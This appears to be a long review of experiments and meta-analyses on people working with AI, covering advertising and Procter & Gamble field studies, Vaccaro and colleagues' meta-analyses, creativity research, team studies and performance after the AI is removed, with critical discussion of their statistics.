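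These estimates assume that better text causes people to click. Ju and Aral randomised who worked with an AI, but not how good the text was, and well-written ads may also have had a more interesting message. The platform's software also influenced who saw each ad, so different ads may have reached different kinds of people.

The paper suggests that the effects of better text and worse images cancelled each other out. Its own estimates don't support this for clicks and reading time, because image quality had almost no effect on either. A simpler explanation is that the text improved too little to measurably change clicks. With fewer than four clicks per ad on average, a 1% increase is very hard to detect.

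### Task-focused messages

People paired with an AI sent 62% more messages than people in human pairs and made 62% fewer direct edits to the text. Their share of task-focused messages was about 25% higher, and their share of social or emotional messages was 18% lower. In human pairs, the share of task-focused messages fell from 41% early in the session to 31% near the end, while in human-AI pairs it stayed at about 55%.

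Because Ju and Aral assigned partners at random, the kind of partner caused these differences. But the AI's instructions probably contributed. It was instructed to consult its partner before every action, explain its plans and ask a question if the person went quiet. An AI that worked silently until given an order might have produced far fewer messages, so the result applies to this agent and not to AI teammates in general.

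Ju and Aral also report that task-focused people did better work with an AI. The table shows the average difference associated with a share of task-focused messages 10 percentage points higher, such as 60% instead of 50%.

| | Human pairs | Human-AI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Text rating (out of 7) | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Image rating (out of 7) | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Ads per person | −0.42 | +0.05 |

The experiment did not randomly assign participants to discuss only the task or to chat, so this link may not be causal. People who kept to the task may have been more careful or more interested in advertising, and would have made better ads anyway. The work could also have affected the messages, since a person whose ads are going well may have fewer frustrations to share.

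The results for human pairs make a simple causal explanation less plausible. In those pairs, more talk about the task went with fewer and slightly worse ads, perhaps because pairs that were struggling had more to sort out. This correlation doesn't justify advising human teams to talk less about their work, and the evidence for advising people to avoid small talk with an AI is no better. The differences in ratings are also tiny. Researchers could test for a causal effect by randomly asking some participants to keep to the task and others to get to know their partner first.

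Ju and Aral have also suggested that people delegate more and focus more on the task when they realise that their partner is an AI, but neither difference is significant in the latest appendix. Only 56 people in the comparison thought their partner was human, which the researchers acknowledge is too few to be conclusive.

The researchers randomised the AI's personality by instructing it to be high or low on each of five traits, such as agreeableness. An earlier version of the paper reported that some combinations worked well. For example, pairs of an agreeable AI and an extraverted person submitted more ads. But that version tested 25 combinations of traits on five measures of the amount and type of work people did, and only five of the 125 results were significant, when about six would be expected by chance. This evidence is too weak to justify matching AI personalities to a company's staff.

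### Two kinds of field experiment

The experiments test different things, mainly because Ju and Aral's AI always replaced a person, while some of the Procter & Gamble teams had two people and an AI.

| | Product proposals | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI | Assisted individuals and pairs | Replaced one member of a pair |
| Participants | Employees working on their own unit's problems | Online workers |
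| Length | One-day workshop | About 46 minutes |
| Real-world element | The workers, the problems and the company's routine | The audience for the ads |
| Judges | Experts | Online raters and the public |
| People working alone without AI | Yes | No |
| AI working alone | Quality not reported | Not tested |

The two experiments are therefore field experiments in different senses. Procter & Gamble's employees knew their products and might be affected by the results, but the researchers couldn't observe which proposals became successful products. The advertising experiment had a real audience, but its participants worked on a research platform for a client they would probably never deal with again. The Procter & Gamble experiment better shows how employees might use AI, while the advertising experiment is better evidence on whether customers notice the difference AI makes.

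At Procter & Gamble, people working alone without AI wrote weaker proposals than pairs did, so an AI that took a colleague's place had room to improve their work. The advertising experiment didn't test people working alone, so it's unknown whether they would also have made weaker ads than pairs.

Neither experiment can establish synergy, because neither reports how good the AI's work was by itself. The omission is serious for the product proposals, because many participants submitted texts in which more than three quarters of the sentences came almost unchanged from the AI. The researchers asked GPT-4o to solve the same problems by itself, but they reported only how similar its answers were to one another. If the experts had rated those answers too, the experiment could have shown how much the employees added.

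Most of the pairs in both experiments were also strangers who worked together only once. Colleagues who know each other's strengths spend less time coordinating, so they might gain less from replacing one of them with an AI. But people who used the same AI for months might learn which of its ideas to reject, which participants at Procter & Gamble had only a day to learn.

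## Meta-analyses of people working with AI

Estimates of how much AI helps vary between experiments, partly because the tasks differ and partly by chance. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate an average effect. In large meta-analyses from 2024 and 2026, people working with AI did roughly half a standard deviation better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither meta-analysis estimates the effect of adding an AI to a group.

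### How a meta-analysis combines experiments

Researchers convert each result to a standardised effect and then take a weighted average. The simplest method weights each effect by 1/v, where v is its sampling variance, or how much the estimate would vary across repeats of the experiment with new participants. Large experiments have a small v, so they count for more.

This method assumes that all the experiments are measuring the same true effect, which is implausible if some test doctors reading scans and others test programmers. A random-effects model allows the true effects to differ, with a variance called τ² (tau squared), and uses these weights instead:

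1/(v + τ²)

Suppose a large experiment finds an effect of 0.2 with v = 0.01, and a small one finds 0.8 with v = 0.09. The simple method gives an average of 0.26, close to the large experiment's result. A random-effects model with τ² = 0.40 gives 0.47, almost halfway between the two. Small experiments therefore influence the average much more when true effects vary a lot, which is a problem if small experiments tend to overestimate the effect.

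One experiment also often produces several effects. If it compares three versions of an AI with the same unaided people, and measures both speed and accuracy, it produces six. These six effects are not independent, like the comparisons in Yan and colleagues' experiment that shared one human-only group. Treating them as independent makes the average seem more certain than it is and can also distort it. If ten experiments report one effect of 0.2 each, and an eleventh reports ten effects of 0.8, the average of all 20 effects is 0.50, but the average across the 11 experiments is 0.25.

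To deal with this, Vaccaro and colleagues used a three-level model, which groups effects by experiment and estimates separately how much they vary within and between experiments. They also grouped effects by experiment when calculating uncertainty. The model keeps every effect without giving ten effects from one experiment as much weight as ten effects from separate experiments.

### The picture in 2024

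Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis covered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Across 370 effect sizes, people with AI did on average 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (0.07 to 0.39).

The AI alone did better than people alone in 249 of the 370 comparisons. In these, people with AI did 0.73 better than people alone and 0.53 worse than the AI alone, so they got a little under 60% of the improvement they could have had by handing over the task. For example, if people scored 60 and the AI scored 80, the two together would score about 72. People could get this result just by accepting some of the AI's answers.

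A reviewer raised a similar point before publication, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. Vaccaro and colleagues had called an improvement over people alone "weak synergy". The reviewer objected that if a stronger AI was simply improving a weaker person's performance, Google or Photoshop could do the same, and suggested the term "augmentation" instead.

In the 121 comparisons where people were better than the AI, however, people and AI together did 0.39 better than people alone. Accepting a weaker AI's answers at random should have made people do worse, so they must have been fairly good at choosing when to use the AI.

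Comparing the combination with whichever of people or AI did better is slightly biased against the combination, because the higher of two averages is often higher partly by luck. If people and AI are equally good and each average has a standard error of 0.2, the higher one will be about 0.11 too high on average. A combination that was just as good would then appear to fall short by about 0.11. The bias disappears when one of the two is clearly better, so it can't explain much of the 0.53 shortfall.

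The combination also looks better to someone who doesn't know whether to rely on themselves or on the AI. It did 0.64 better than people alone and about 0.30 better than the AI alone, though the interval for the second figure just includes zero. On average, it therefore did about 0.47 better than choosing between the two by coin toss. Testing both first and using the better one would have worked better still.

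### Decisions and creation

Vaccaro and colleagues also compared decision tasks, which involve choosing from a set of options or giving a number, with creation tasks, which involve an open-ended response. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the research, gives detecting deepfakes and forecasting demand as examples of decision tasks, and summarising social media posts and generating images as examples of creation tasks.

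| Task | Effects | Difference from the better of people or AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |

The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant (p = 0.006), but the gain on creation tasks is not. The press release made the stronger claim that people and AI together are often better than either alone at creative tasks. "Creation" also includes tasks that aren't creative work, such as translating code between programming languages.

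Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks suit a partnership because they combine parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. Their figures support another explanation. On creation tasks, people with AI beat the AI alone by 1.07 but beat people alone by only 0.52, so people must usually have been much better than the AI. On decision tasks, the gain was larger over people (0.65) than over the AI (0.22). Since combinations did best where people were stronger than the AI, creation tasks may have had an advantage only because the AIs of 2020 to 2023 were poor at open-ended work. If so, the advantage should shrink as AI gets better at it.

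### An update carried out by AI agents

Vaccaro and colleagues published an update in October 2026 that covers only generative AI, and almost none of its studies were in the earlier analysis.

| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| 95% interval | 0.53 to 0.74 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
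| Number of effects | 370 | 1,955 |
| Compared with the better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% interval | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Number of effects | 370 | 171 |

Augmentation without synergy appeared again in a nearly separate set of experiments with a different kind of AI, which makes the pattern much more credible. Chance could easily explain the change from −0.23 to −0.35, so it doesn't show that synergy has become rarer.

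The figure for synergy is much less reliable than the one for augmentation. It comes from 54 experiments, compared with 451 for augmentation, because most researchers didn't measure the AI alone. Those who did may have chosen tasks they expected the AI to do well. The two averages also come from largely different experiments, so adding 0.53 and 0.35 doesn't show that AI alone beats people by 0.88.

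Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to do most of the work of their meta-analysis. They started with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. An agent then followed citations to and from every paper that qualified, bringing the total to 15,495. GPT-6.1 Sol screened the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. GPT-6 Astra looked for the full texts, accepted 420 papers and extracted their data. The agents repeat this process on a schedule, so the averages on the project's website will change as new papers appear.

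To check the agents' work, Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 30 papers at each stage themselves. Claude Fable 5.1, a model from a different company, checked another 30 per stage. Its decisions matched the agents' for 90% of abstracts and 83% of full papers, and it found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The mismatches on full papers occurred when it couldn't open the text.

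These checks are encouraging, but the samples are small. Although no errors were found in 30 papers, nearly one in ten of all the papers could still contain errors. The checks also can't show how many suitable papers the agents missed. The first screening rejected about 13,000 records. If 1% of those belonged in the analysis, it would be missing about 130 papers, almost a third of the number it includes. Their absence would change the averages only if their results differed from the rest.

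### What goes with better results

In the 2026 analysis, as in the 2024 one, people gained more from AI when it was better than they were (p = 0.007). This happened mainly on decision tasks, where the AI alone clearly outperformed people. On creation tasks, people and the AI were about equally good.

Vaccaro and colleagues do not report finding again the greater synergy on creation tasks seen in 2024. This fits the idea that the advantage depended on AI being bad at these tasks, which it no longer is. But with only 54 experiments on synergy, the analysis could easily miss a moderate advantage. For now, the 2024 result is a weak reason to expect people and AI together to do better on creative work than AI alone.

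Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with greater augmentation (p = 0.005) and greater synergy (p = 0.031). The 2024 analysis included only four effects from divided work, taken from three experiments. Two of these experiments show why the division matters. In an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI classified the images for which its confidence was higher than the confidence predicted for a person, and people classified the rest. Together they got 84% right, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In an experiment by Lai and colleagues, people edited summaries drafted by an AI. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI's own summaries and 5.8 for those people wrote from scratch.

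The 2024 meta-analysis found that whether an AI explained its answers made no significant difference, but in the 2026 meta-analysis explanations were associated with greater augmentation (p = 0.002). *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible reason for the mixed results. It reanalysed the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded whether participants received feedback, meaning that they learned the right answer after making a decision.

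| AI explained its answers | Effects | Difference from the better of people or AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

This makes sense, because people can't learn which explanations to trust unless they find out when the AI was wrong. Without that feedback, a convincing explanation for a wrong answer may do more harm than the answer alone. However, the positive estimate is uncertain, and none of the experiments randomly varied whether people got feedback. If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations may not help a hiring committee much, because its members might wait years to learn whether they chose well.

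In a 2026 meta-analysis, crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, benefited less from AI than other participants (p < 0.001). This may be because they put in less effort, or because researchers give them different tasks than they give doctors or students.

All of these patterns could reflect other differences between the experiments. For example, if experiments with explanations mostly tested doctors on diagnosis, while those without mostly tested crowdworkers on labelling photographs, the experiments with explanations could show larger gains even if the explanations did nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues examined one characteristic at a time, so their analysis can't separate the characteristics' effects. They also didn't correct for multiple tests, and correcting for only two tests would raise the p-value for the link between division of labour and synergy from 0.031 to 0.062. They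 treat these results as ideas to test in experiments, and the evidence supports little more than that.

### How widely the results vary

Researchers often report I², the percentage of the variation between effects that sampling error doesn't explain. In the 2026 analysis, it was 92.9% for augmentation and 93.8% for synergy, so most of the differences between experiments are probably real. But I² doesn't measure how large those differences are, which someone deciding whether to use AI needs to know.

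The 2024 analysis also reports τ², the estimated variance of the true effects. For augmentation, τ² was 0.40, so true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.63 around their average of 0.64. If they follow a bell curve, AI would make people worse in about 16% of settings. For synergy, the standard deviation was about 1.09 around an average of −0.23, which implies that people and AI together would outperform either alone in about 42% of settings. A similar share of the observed effects on accuracy in decision tasks was positive (140 of 315, or 44%), so the absence of synergy on average doesn't mean that synergy is rare.

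A few unusual experiments also affect the size of the loss. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out the 8 of 54 experiments in the 2026 analysis that fitted the overall pattern worst, the difference from the better of people or AI alone shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 but remained significant. Leaving out 49 of the 451 augmentation experiments lowered the average augmentation effect only from 0.53 to 0.45.

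### Missing and unpublished results

In both analyses, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone. One possible cause is publication bias. An experiment with 25 people per group needs a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations to reach statistical significance. If journals published only significant results, every published experiment of that size would report a difference at least that large, even if the true effect was small. But the larger gains might also be real, for example if smaller experiments gave participants more training.

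The trim-and-fill method estimates how many experiments are missing from how lopsided the results are around the average. It found none missing from the 2026 analysis, but Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't rule out bias. The estimate of 0.53 is probably more likely to be too high than too low. Publication bias is a less plausible explanation for the negative synergy result, since researchers and journals would presumably prefer to report that people and AI work well together.

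Vaccaro and colleagues also included only peer-reviewed papers in English. This excludes preprints, such as Ju and Aral's advertising experiment, and delays including experiments with new models. The averages therefore reflect the models available when researchers ran the experiments more than the best current ones.

The averages also don't reflect how serious different mistakes are. Another reviewer of the 2024 paper pointed out that people often supervise AI in medicine or criminal justice to catch rare but serious errors. If a doctor prevents one fatal mistake but introduces several trivial ones, the AI alone could be more accurate on average, but a hospital would still have good reason to keep the doctor involved.

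### Creative quality and variety

Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled 28 studies of creative work published or posted by May 2025, including preprints.

| Comparison | Effects | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity of AI alone, compared with people | 100 | −0.05 | −0.26 to +0.16 |
| Creativity of people with AI, compared with people alone | 21 | +0.27 | +0.02 to +0.53 |
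| Variety of ideas from people with AI, compared with people alone | 6 | −0.86 | −1.33 to −0.40 |

The first result doesn't show that AI and people are equally creative. Most of the models were GPT-4 or older, and trim-and-fill changed the estimate from −0.05 to +0.36 in the AI's favour. Holzner and colleagues used one effect per experiment to keep the effects independent, but 52 of the 100 effects come from a single paper with 467 participants, so many of these presumably involve the same people.

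AI seems to help people produce more creative work, but the evidence is fragile. Leaving out just one effect can make the average gain statistically insignificant. Six of the 21 effects come from one paper, *An empirical investigation of the impact of ChatGPT on creativity*, so leaving out one effect at a time can't show how much the result depends on that paper.

GPT-3.5 helped people more than GPT-4 did, and laypeople gained more than academics or business people, but both findings depend heavily on that paper. It contributed six of the eight effects for GPT-3.5 and six of the seven for laypeople. The two findings therefore rest on nearly the same evidence, and they don't show that a weaker model makes a better creative partner.

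The loss of variety is larger and more robust, although it is based on six effects from four studies. After removing the most extreme effect, Holzner and colleagues still found a loss of 0.66 (95% interval 0.40 to 0.91). *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* reanalysed several sets of ideas and found that those produced with AI were significantly less varied in all 32 comparisons. Some of these comparisons apply different measures to the same ideas, so they are not all independent, but they make it unlikely that the loss depends on one way of measuring similarity.

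### Whether the averages apply to groups

Vaccaro and colleagues do not report how many experiments in either of their meta-analyses involved groups. In 2024, they used the individual as their unit of analysis and did not record how many people worked together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems they studied, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The 2026 update again compares "the human alone" with a human and an AI. The averages therefore mostly describe individuals using AI.

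Readers can't identify group experiments by the word "team" in a title, because it can mean one person with one AI, as it does under the definition in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*.

A meta-analysis of human-AI teams in health care may have the same limitation. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises the results, which Liu and colleagues pooled from 52 studies. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. These results support the general pattern of augmentation without reliable synergy, but they don't show what an AI adds when clinicians are already discussing a case with one another.

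An average gain for individuals may overstate the gain for groups, because colleagues can already provide some of the same help, such as spotting an error or suggesting an alternative. The Procter & Gamble results suggest this, though not conclusively. But the gain for groups could be larger if an AI helps members share information or settle disagreements, which people working alone don't have to do.

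A meta-analysis of the effect on groups would need to treat each group as a unit, because members influence one another and their scores are not independent. If scores within groups of three have a correlation of 0.5, 138 people provide only as much information about the average as 69 people working separately. If each group makes one joint decision, the same 138 people provide 46 observations. The meta-analysis would also need to separate experiments that add an AI to a group from those that replace a member with one.

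## Longer collaborations and performance after the AI is removed

Most experiments on AI in groups last between ten minutes and a day. Colleagues usually work together for much longer, and may tire of an AI, come to depend on it or get better at using it over time. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies of people working with AI agents and found that researchers had paid little attention to whether teams improve over the long term. Most of the longer studies have no teams without AI for comparison, and the best tests of what people retain after the AI is removed were done on individuals rather than groups.

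### What a single session cannot show

A gain measured in one session leaves four questions open, and each needs its own test.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the gain last? | Compare groups with and without AI again weeks later, on equally hard tasks |
| Does it transfer? | Give both sets of groups a new problem that they can't solve by remembering earlier answers |
| Do people keep it without the AI? | Remove the AI and compare them with people who never had it |
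| Does the group coordinate better? | Measure whether members share what they know, avoid duplicating work and catch one another's mistakes |

All four tests need a comparison group, because human teams also improve with practice. Suppose teams with AI average 75 points in week 1 and 80 in week 6, while human-only teams go from 65 to 76. The teams with AI improve, but their lead shrinks from 10 points to 4. If they then score 72 on a new problem without the AI, and the human-only teams score 76, practicing with AI for six weeks would have prepared them less well than practicing without it.

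Coordination is the hardest to isolate, since a team can also score higher just because its members know more. Researchers could test members alone as well as together. If teams that used to have an AI do better than other teams, but their members do no better alone than members of those other teams, the difference probably comes from how they work together. Researchers could also move people into new teams. An advantage that depends on knowing particular teammates should then disappear, while a general habit, such as asking quiet members what they know, should carry over.

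### Student teams

In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 48 students in 17 teams through weekly chats of about ten minutes. An AI called Alex Ivy, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, joined every team. They randomly assigned nine teams a version that questioned quick agreement. The other eight got a supportive version that invited quiet members to speak but was not allowed to propose solutions.

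Students rated the supportive version less helpful in every session, and some called it a "yes-man". But their ratings of how well the team combined ideas and dealt with disagreement started lower in teams with the supportive AI than in the others and ended higher (p = 0.015). In a one-session experiment, the questioning AI would have scored higher on both measures.

The supportive AI may have gradually drawn people into the discussion, or teams may have bonded over a teammate they found annoying. Teams that rated the AI less helpful reported more improvement in their collaboration (a correlation of 0.64), which fits the second explanation. The researchers also revised both versions of the AI after the first session. They argue that this doesn't bias the comparison because both versions changed at the same time, but the revision could have helped the supportive version more, and that alone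 could make the two sets of teams change differently over time.

The analysis covers only four sessions, because a technical fault spoiled the third session, and the sixth used much longer instructions. More importantly, no team worked without an AI, and the researchers measured students' opinions of their collaboration rather than the quality of their work. Ratings might have risen in any team that met weekly. The experiment is good evidence that first impressions of an AI teammate can mislead, but it can't show that either version made teams better.

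In many student projects, each person uses AI privately rather than working with it as a shared teammate. In *Students' Perception Accuracy of Partners' AI Use*, Graf, Beinstingel and colleagues (2026) surveyed 103 pairs three times during a month-long programming project to check whether partners agreed about which of them relied on AI more. If Ana and Ben each think they are the heavier user, at least one of them is wrong, and Ana might assume that Ben understands code that AI generated for him.

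At the start, 24% of pairs disagreed substantially about this, and 14% still did near the end. Pairs that disagreed more at the start got slightly lower project scores (a correlation of −0.20). The link was much stronger among pairs with weak earlier grades, for whom a disagreement just large enough to count as substantial was associated with a score about 3 points lower out of 100. Pairs with strong earlier grades showed almost no difference. Students mostly guessed their partner's habits from their own, and weekly side-by-side programming sessions did little to correct these guesses.

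These results are observational. Partners who communicate badly for other reasons may misjudge each other and also write worse programs. Every pair was free to use AI, so the study can't show whether AI helped or harmed the projects overall.

*Less Deliberate in Teams* (Nizamani, Nizamani et al., 2026) followed 96 students, about 69% of those enrolled in a course, through three individual and three team assignments in one semester. The share who said they had not checked the AI's output rose from 7% on individual assignments to 33% on team assignments. Perhaps each member assumed somebody else would check. But the share who said they hadn't used AI at all also rose, from 13% to 34%, partly because the first team assignment involved no coding. Students who did not use AI had nothing to check, so much of the apparent drop in checking may just reflect lower use.

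### Software and workplace teams

Tomaz, Guenes and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity*, tracked software teams at a large consulting firm for about 13 months, before and after they received GitHub Copilot (an AI coding assistant) and an internal chatbot. The researchers started with ten suitable projects but kept only three, which included 21 professionals. They dropped two because they expected little engagement, three because they couldn't extract the data and two because of client confidentiality. The study had no comparison team that continued without AI.

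Their main result comes from one project and uses story points, which are a team's own estimates of how large each task is.

| | Before AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story points planned | 447 | 1,155 | +158% |
| Story points completed | 281 | 447 | +59% |
| Share of planned points completed | 63% | 39% | −24 points |

Developers submitted about the same amount of code throughout the study, so Tomaz and colleagues conclude that each line became more valuable. The team may instead have started giving more points to the same amount of work. Planned points rose much faster than completed ones, and they report significance tests for planned and unfinished points but not for completed ones. For one of the project's two squads, the "before" period also ran ten weeks past the date listed for the tools' introduction.

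The results for code quality were mixed. Serious issues fell from 1,624 to 825 in this project and from 313 to 261 in another, but rose from 33 to 62 in the third. The study shows that a team can use AI for months while completing more work by its own measure, but it can't show how much of the increase came from the AI.

*Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams* (Caraeni, Shick and Lan, 2026) did include a team without AI. Three six-person teams at a digital agency each spent six weeks building the same web page. The team without AI planned its own work, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 planned the second team's work by itself. For the third team, Claude drafted the plan and the members then had to look for risks it had missed.

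| | Claude planned | People planned | Both planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of planning | 0.4 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Problems that the plan had missed | 7 of 11 | 3 of 14 | 2 of 15 |
| Work redone | 14.2% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| Hours to recover from a changed request | 6.5 | 3.8 | 3.2 |

The pattern fits the idea that people build a shared understanding of a project by planning it, and need that understanding when something goes wrong. But only one team used each method, so the results could equally reflect which team had the best developers. The significance tests count each team's three two-week work periods as separate evidence, but more weeks with the same team can't show how another team would perform. The researchers also designed the combined method after analysing the other two teams' results, so they already knew where that way of planning might fail.

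Randomised evidence from workplaces is scarce. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly gave individual workers access to Microsoft's Copilot. The effects did not differ detectably between workers whose close colleagues mostly lacked access and those with more colleagues who had it. But even in the latter group, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average, so a benefit that appears only when a whole team uses AI would have been easy to miss.

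Interviews give a better idea of what happens when an AI joins established teams. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* describes an agent that a large technology company added to more than 20 of its teams over five months. The agent found one engineer's design document in an old chat, which helped get it approved. It also tagged a vice-president in 16 software bugs and left so many mistaken comments on one document that several developers lost part of a morning. The researchers interviewed 17 users, chosen partly for their differing opinions. They did not measure team performance, so the study does not show whether the agent's help outweighed its interruptions.

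Records of coding agents cover far more work, but they are also weak evidence about teams. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects' willingness to accept agents' code stayed fairly stable as the projects developed. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) cites earlier research in which projects accepted 83.8% of 567 contributions written with Claude Code. A high acceptance rate shows that the code was usable, but a team could still lose time if its members spent longer reviewing the code than they would have spent writing it.

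*AI Hasn't Fixed Teamwork, But It Shifted Collaborative Culture* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the longest of these studies and the most relevant to coordination. It draws on interviews with 15 members of a software organisation in 2023 and 10 people in 2025, many of them the same. In 2023, people hoped that AI would track progress and keep projects aligned. Two years later, they used it mainly to speed up their own coding and writing, and problems with communication and accountability remained. These are recollections from a single organisation, but they suggest that faster individual work need not improve teamwork, even after two years.

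### A research sprint with AI

*We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) describes a much shorter collaboration, with a silent observer in each team. Twelve AI researchers, in three teams of four, had 100 minutes to write an empirical paper on how to follow the development of a research idea and find its gaps. They could freely use Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot, but had a strict deadline for each stage. According to the report's subtitle, the AI worked but the research didn't.

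The teams had trouble keeping up with what the AI produced. Observers logged 33 uses of AI. Team members accepted the output once and modified it five times, and the observers recorded no decision for the other 27. Two teams admitted that they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting". After about half an hour, one team decided not to use AI to design its experiment, the stage where a mistake would have been hardest to undo.

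The researchers also worked in separate conversations with the AI, so teammates couldn't see the assumptions behind each other's results. In one team, a single member combined the pieces using their own judgement. Another team got a summary from Claude that was full of unexplained acronyms, and members of the third waited for colleagues to choose a dataset. When asked what they would change, all the teams wanted to work through the stages together instead of in parallel, and none asked for a stronger model.

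The sprint doesn't show that the research failed, because nobody scored the papers. An AI system working without people also produced a complete draft, and nobody scored that either. The 27 blanks could mean that people used the output unchecked, that they made decisions privately or that the observers were too busy to record their decisions. The observers probably also missed many uses, since they recorded only 33, which is fewer than three per researcher in 100 minutes.

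No team worked without AI, and any four people trying to write a paper in 100 minutes would probably cut corners. All three teams had the same problems, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if only 40% of such teams had these problems, three randomly chosen teams would all have them about 6% of the time (0.4³). These three weren't randomly chosen, and they shared an organisation, a deadline and a set of tools. Sankaran and Banerjee acknowledge most of these limits and present their explanations as hypotheses.

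They propose giving teams a shared AI workspace with fixed points at which members review its output together. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) tested a similar idea in 1,482 sessions. Adding collaborators could lower performance if the team had no structure for coordinating, while a shared memory and required approvals raised it, especially in teams of three. The human members were simulated, so the result is a reason to try the idea with people but doesn't show that it works for them.

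### Tests after the AI is taken away

The clearest evidence on what people retain comes from experiments that removed the AI and retested people. These experiments all tested individuals, not groups.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises an influential 2025 study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues. Students with unrestricted access to AI did better in practice sessions than students without AI, but worse when they later worked unaided. The researchers would have missed this harm if they had tested students only during practice. A version of the AI designed to guide students largely avoided it.

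Performance can also fall after very little use. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 168 people answered reading questions, half of them with an AI for the early ones. Everyone answered the last three unaided. People who had lost the AI got 76% of these right, compared with 89% for people who never had it, and they skipped more questions. Brief help is unlikely to have damaged anyone's ability to read, so the gap probably reflects lower effort or annoyance at losing the AI. A test a week later would show whether the gap lasts.

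Other experiments found that people kept some of the benefit after the AI was removed. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. Students with AI did better on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain persisted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. If students chose how to use the AI, the more motivated ones may have preferred tutoring, which could explain the difference.

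*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found no harm after the AI was removed, and a modest benefit for less educated participants. But its follow-up questions were about the same task, so the benefit may not transfer to a new task.

Comparisons between people who chose to use AI and people who didn't are harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. This may be because weaker solvers asked for more help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working unaided found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. A fall of that size would matter a great deal to patients, but other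 things may have changed at the clinics in that time.

The experiments on creativity are older but followed people for longer. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, gave 61 students creative tasks over seven days, with or without ChatGPT, and followed up 30 days later. ChatGPT made students more creative while they had it. When they lost it, the advantage disappeared, but their ideas remained more alike.

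*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) found a similar pattern. People who had never used the AI did better in the final unaided test, and those who had received strategies for finding ideas from the AI produced less varied ideas even after it was removed. Perhaps these people remembered the strategies but not how to use them well. Current models may suggest more varied approaches, but people could still get into the habit of using whichever ones the AI gives them.

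When individuals perform worse after an AI is removed, a group's performance need not fall by the same amount. Suppose each of three people has an 89% chance of solving a problem unaided, and the chance falls to 76% after they have relied on an AI. If one correct member is enough to convince the others, the group's chance of success falls only from 99.9% to 98.6%. If at least two members must be right, it falls from 97% to 85%. These figures assume that members succeed or fail independently, but people who have all relied on the same AI may have forgotten the same things, which would make the group's loss larger.

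### Why a gain might fade or grow

One reason a gain might fade is that people may work harder while an AI is new and interesting. For groups, this is still conjecture. In Nixon and colleagues' experiment, ratings of the AI's helpfulness rose and fell with how much it contributed in each session, not with students' earlier trust in AI. But these ratings don't measure effort, and four short sessions may be too few for the interest to wear off.

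There is some weak evidence that groups rely on AI. Students in Nizamani and colleagues' study reported that they checked less in teams, and the researchers in the sprint said they had no time to check. Neither study shows that reliance increased over time or made the work worse. The evidence that people lose skills through lack of practice comes from individuals, and it is only conjecture that groups lose skills of their own. A team whose AI always summarises the discussion and prompts quiet members might stop doing these things itself. Researchers could test this by removing the AI after a few months and giving the team a problem in which each member holds different facts.

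Software developers interviewed for *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI in the Creativity* (2026) reported less contact with colleagues and weaker mentoring. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, one person said colleagues had stopped answering requests for help because they saw the agent reply and assumed the problem was being handled. The agent hadn't solved it, so the person got less help than before.

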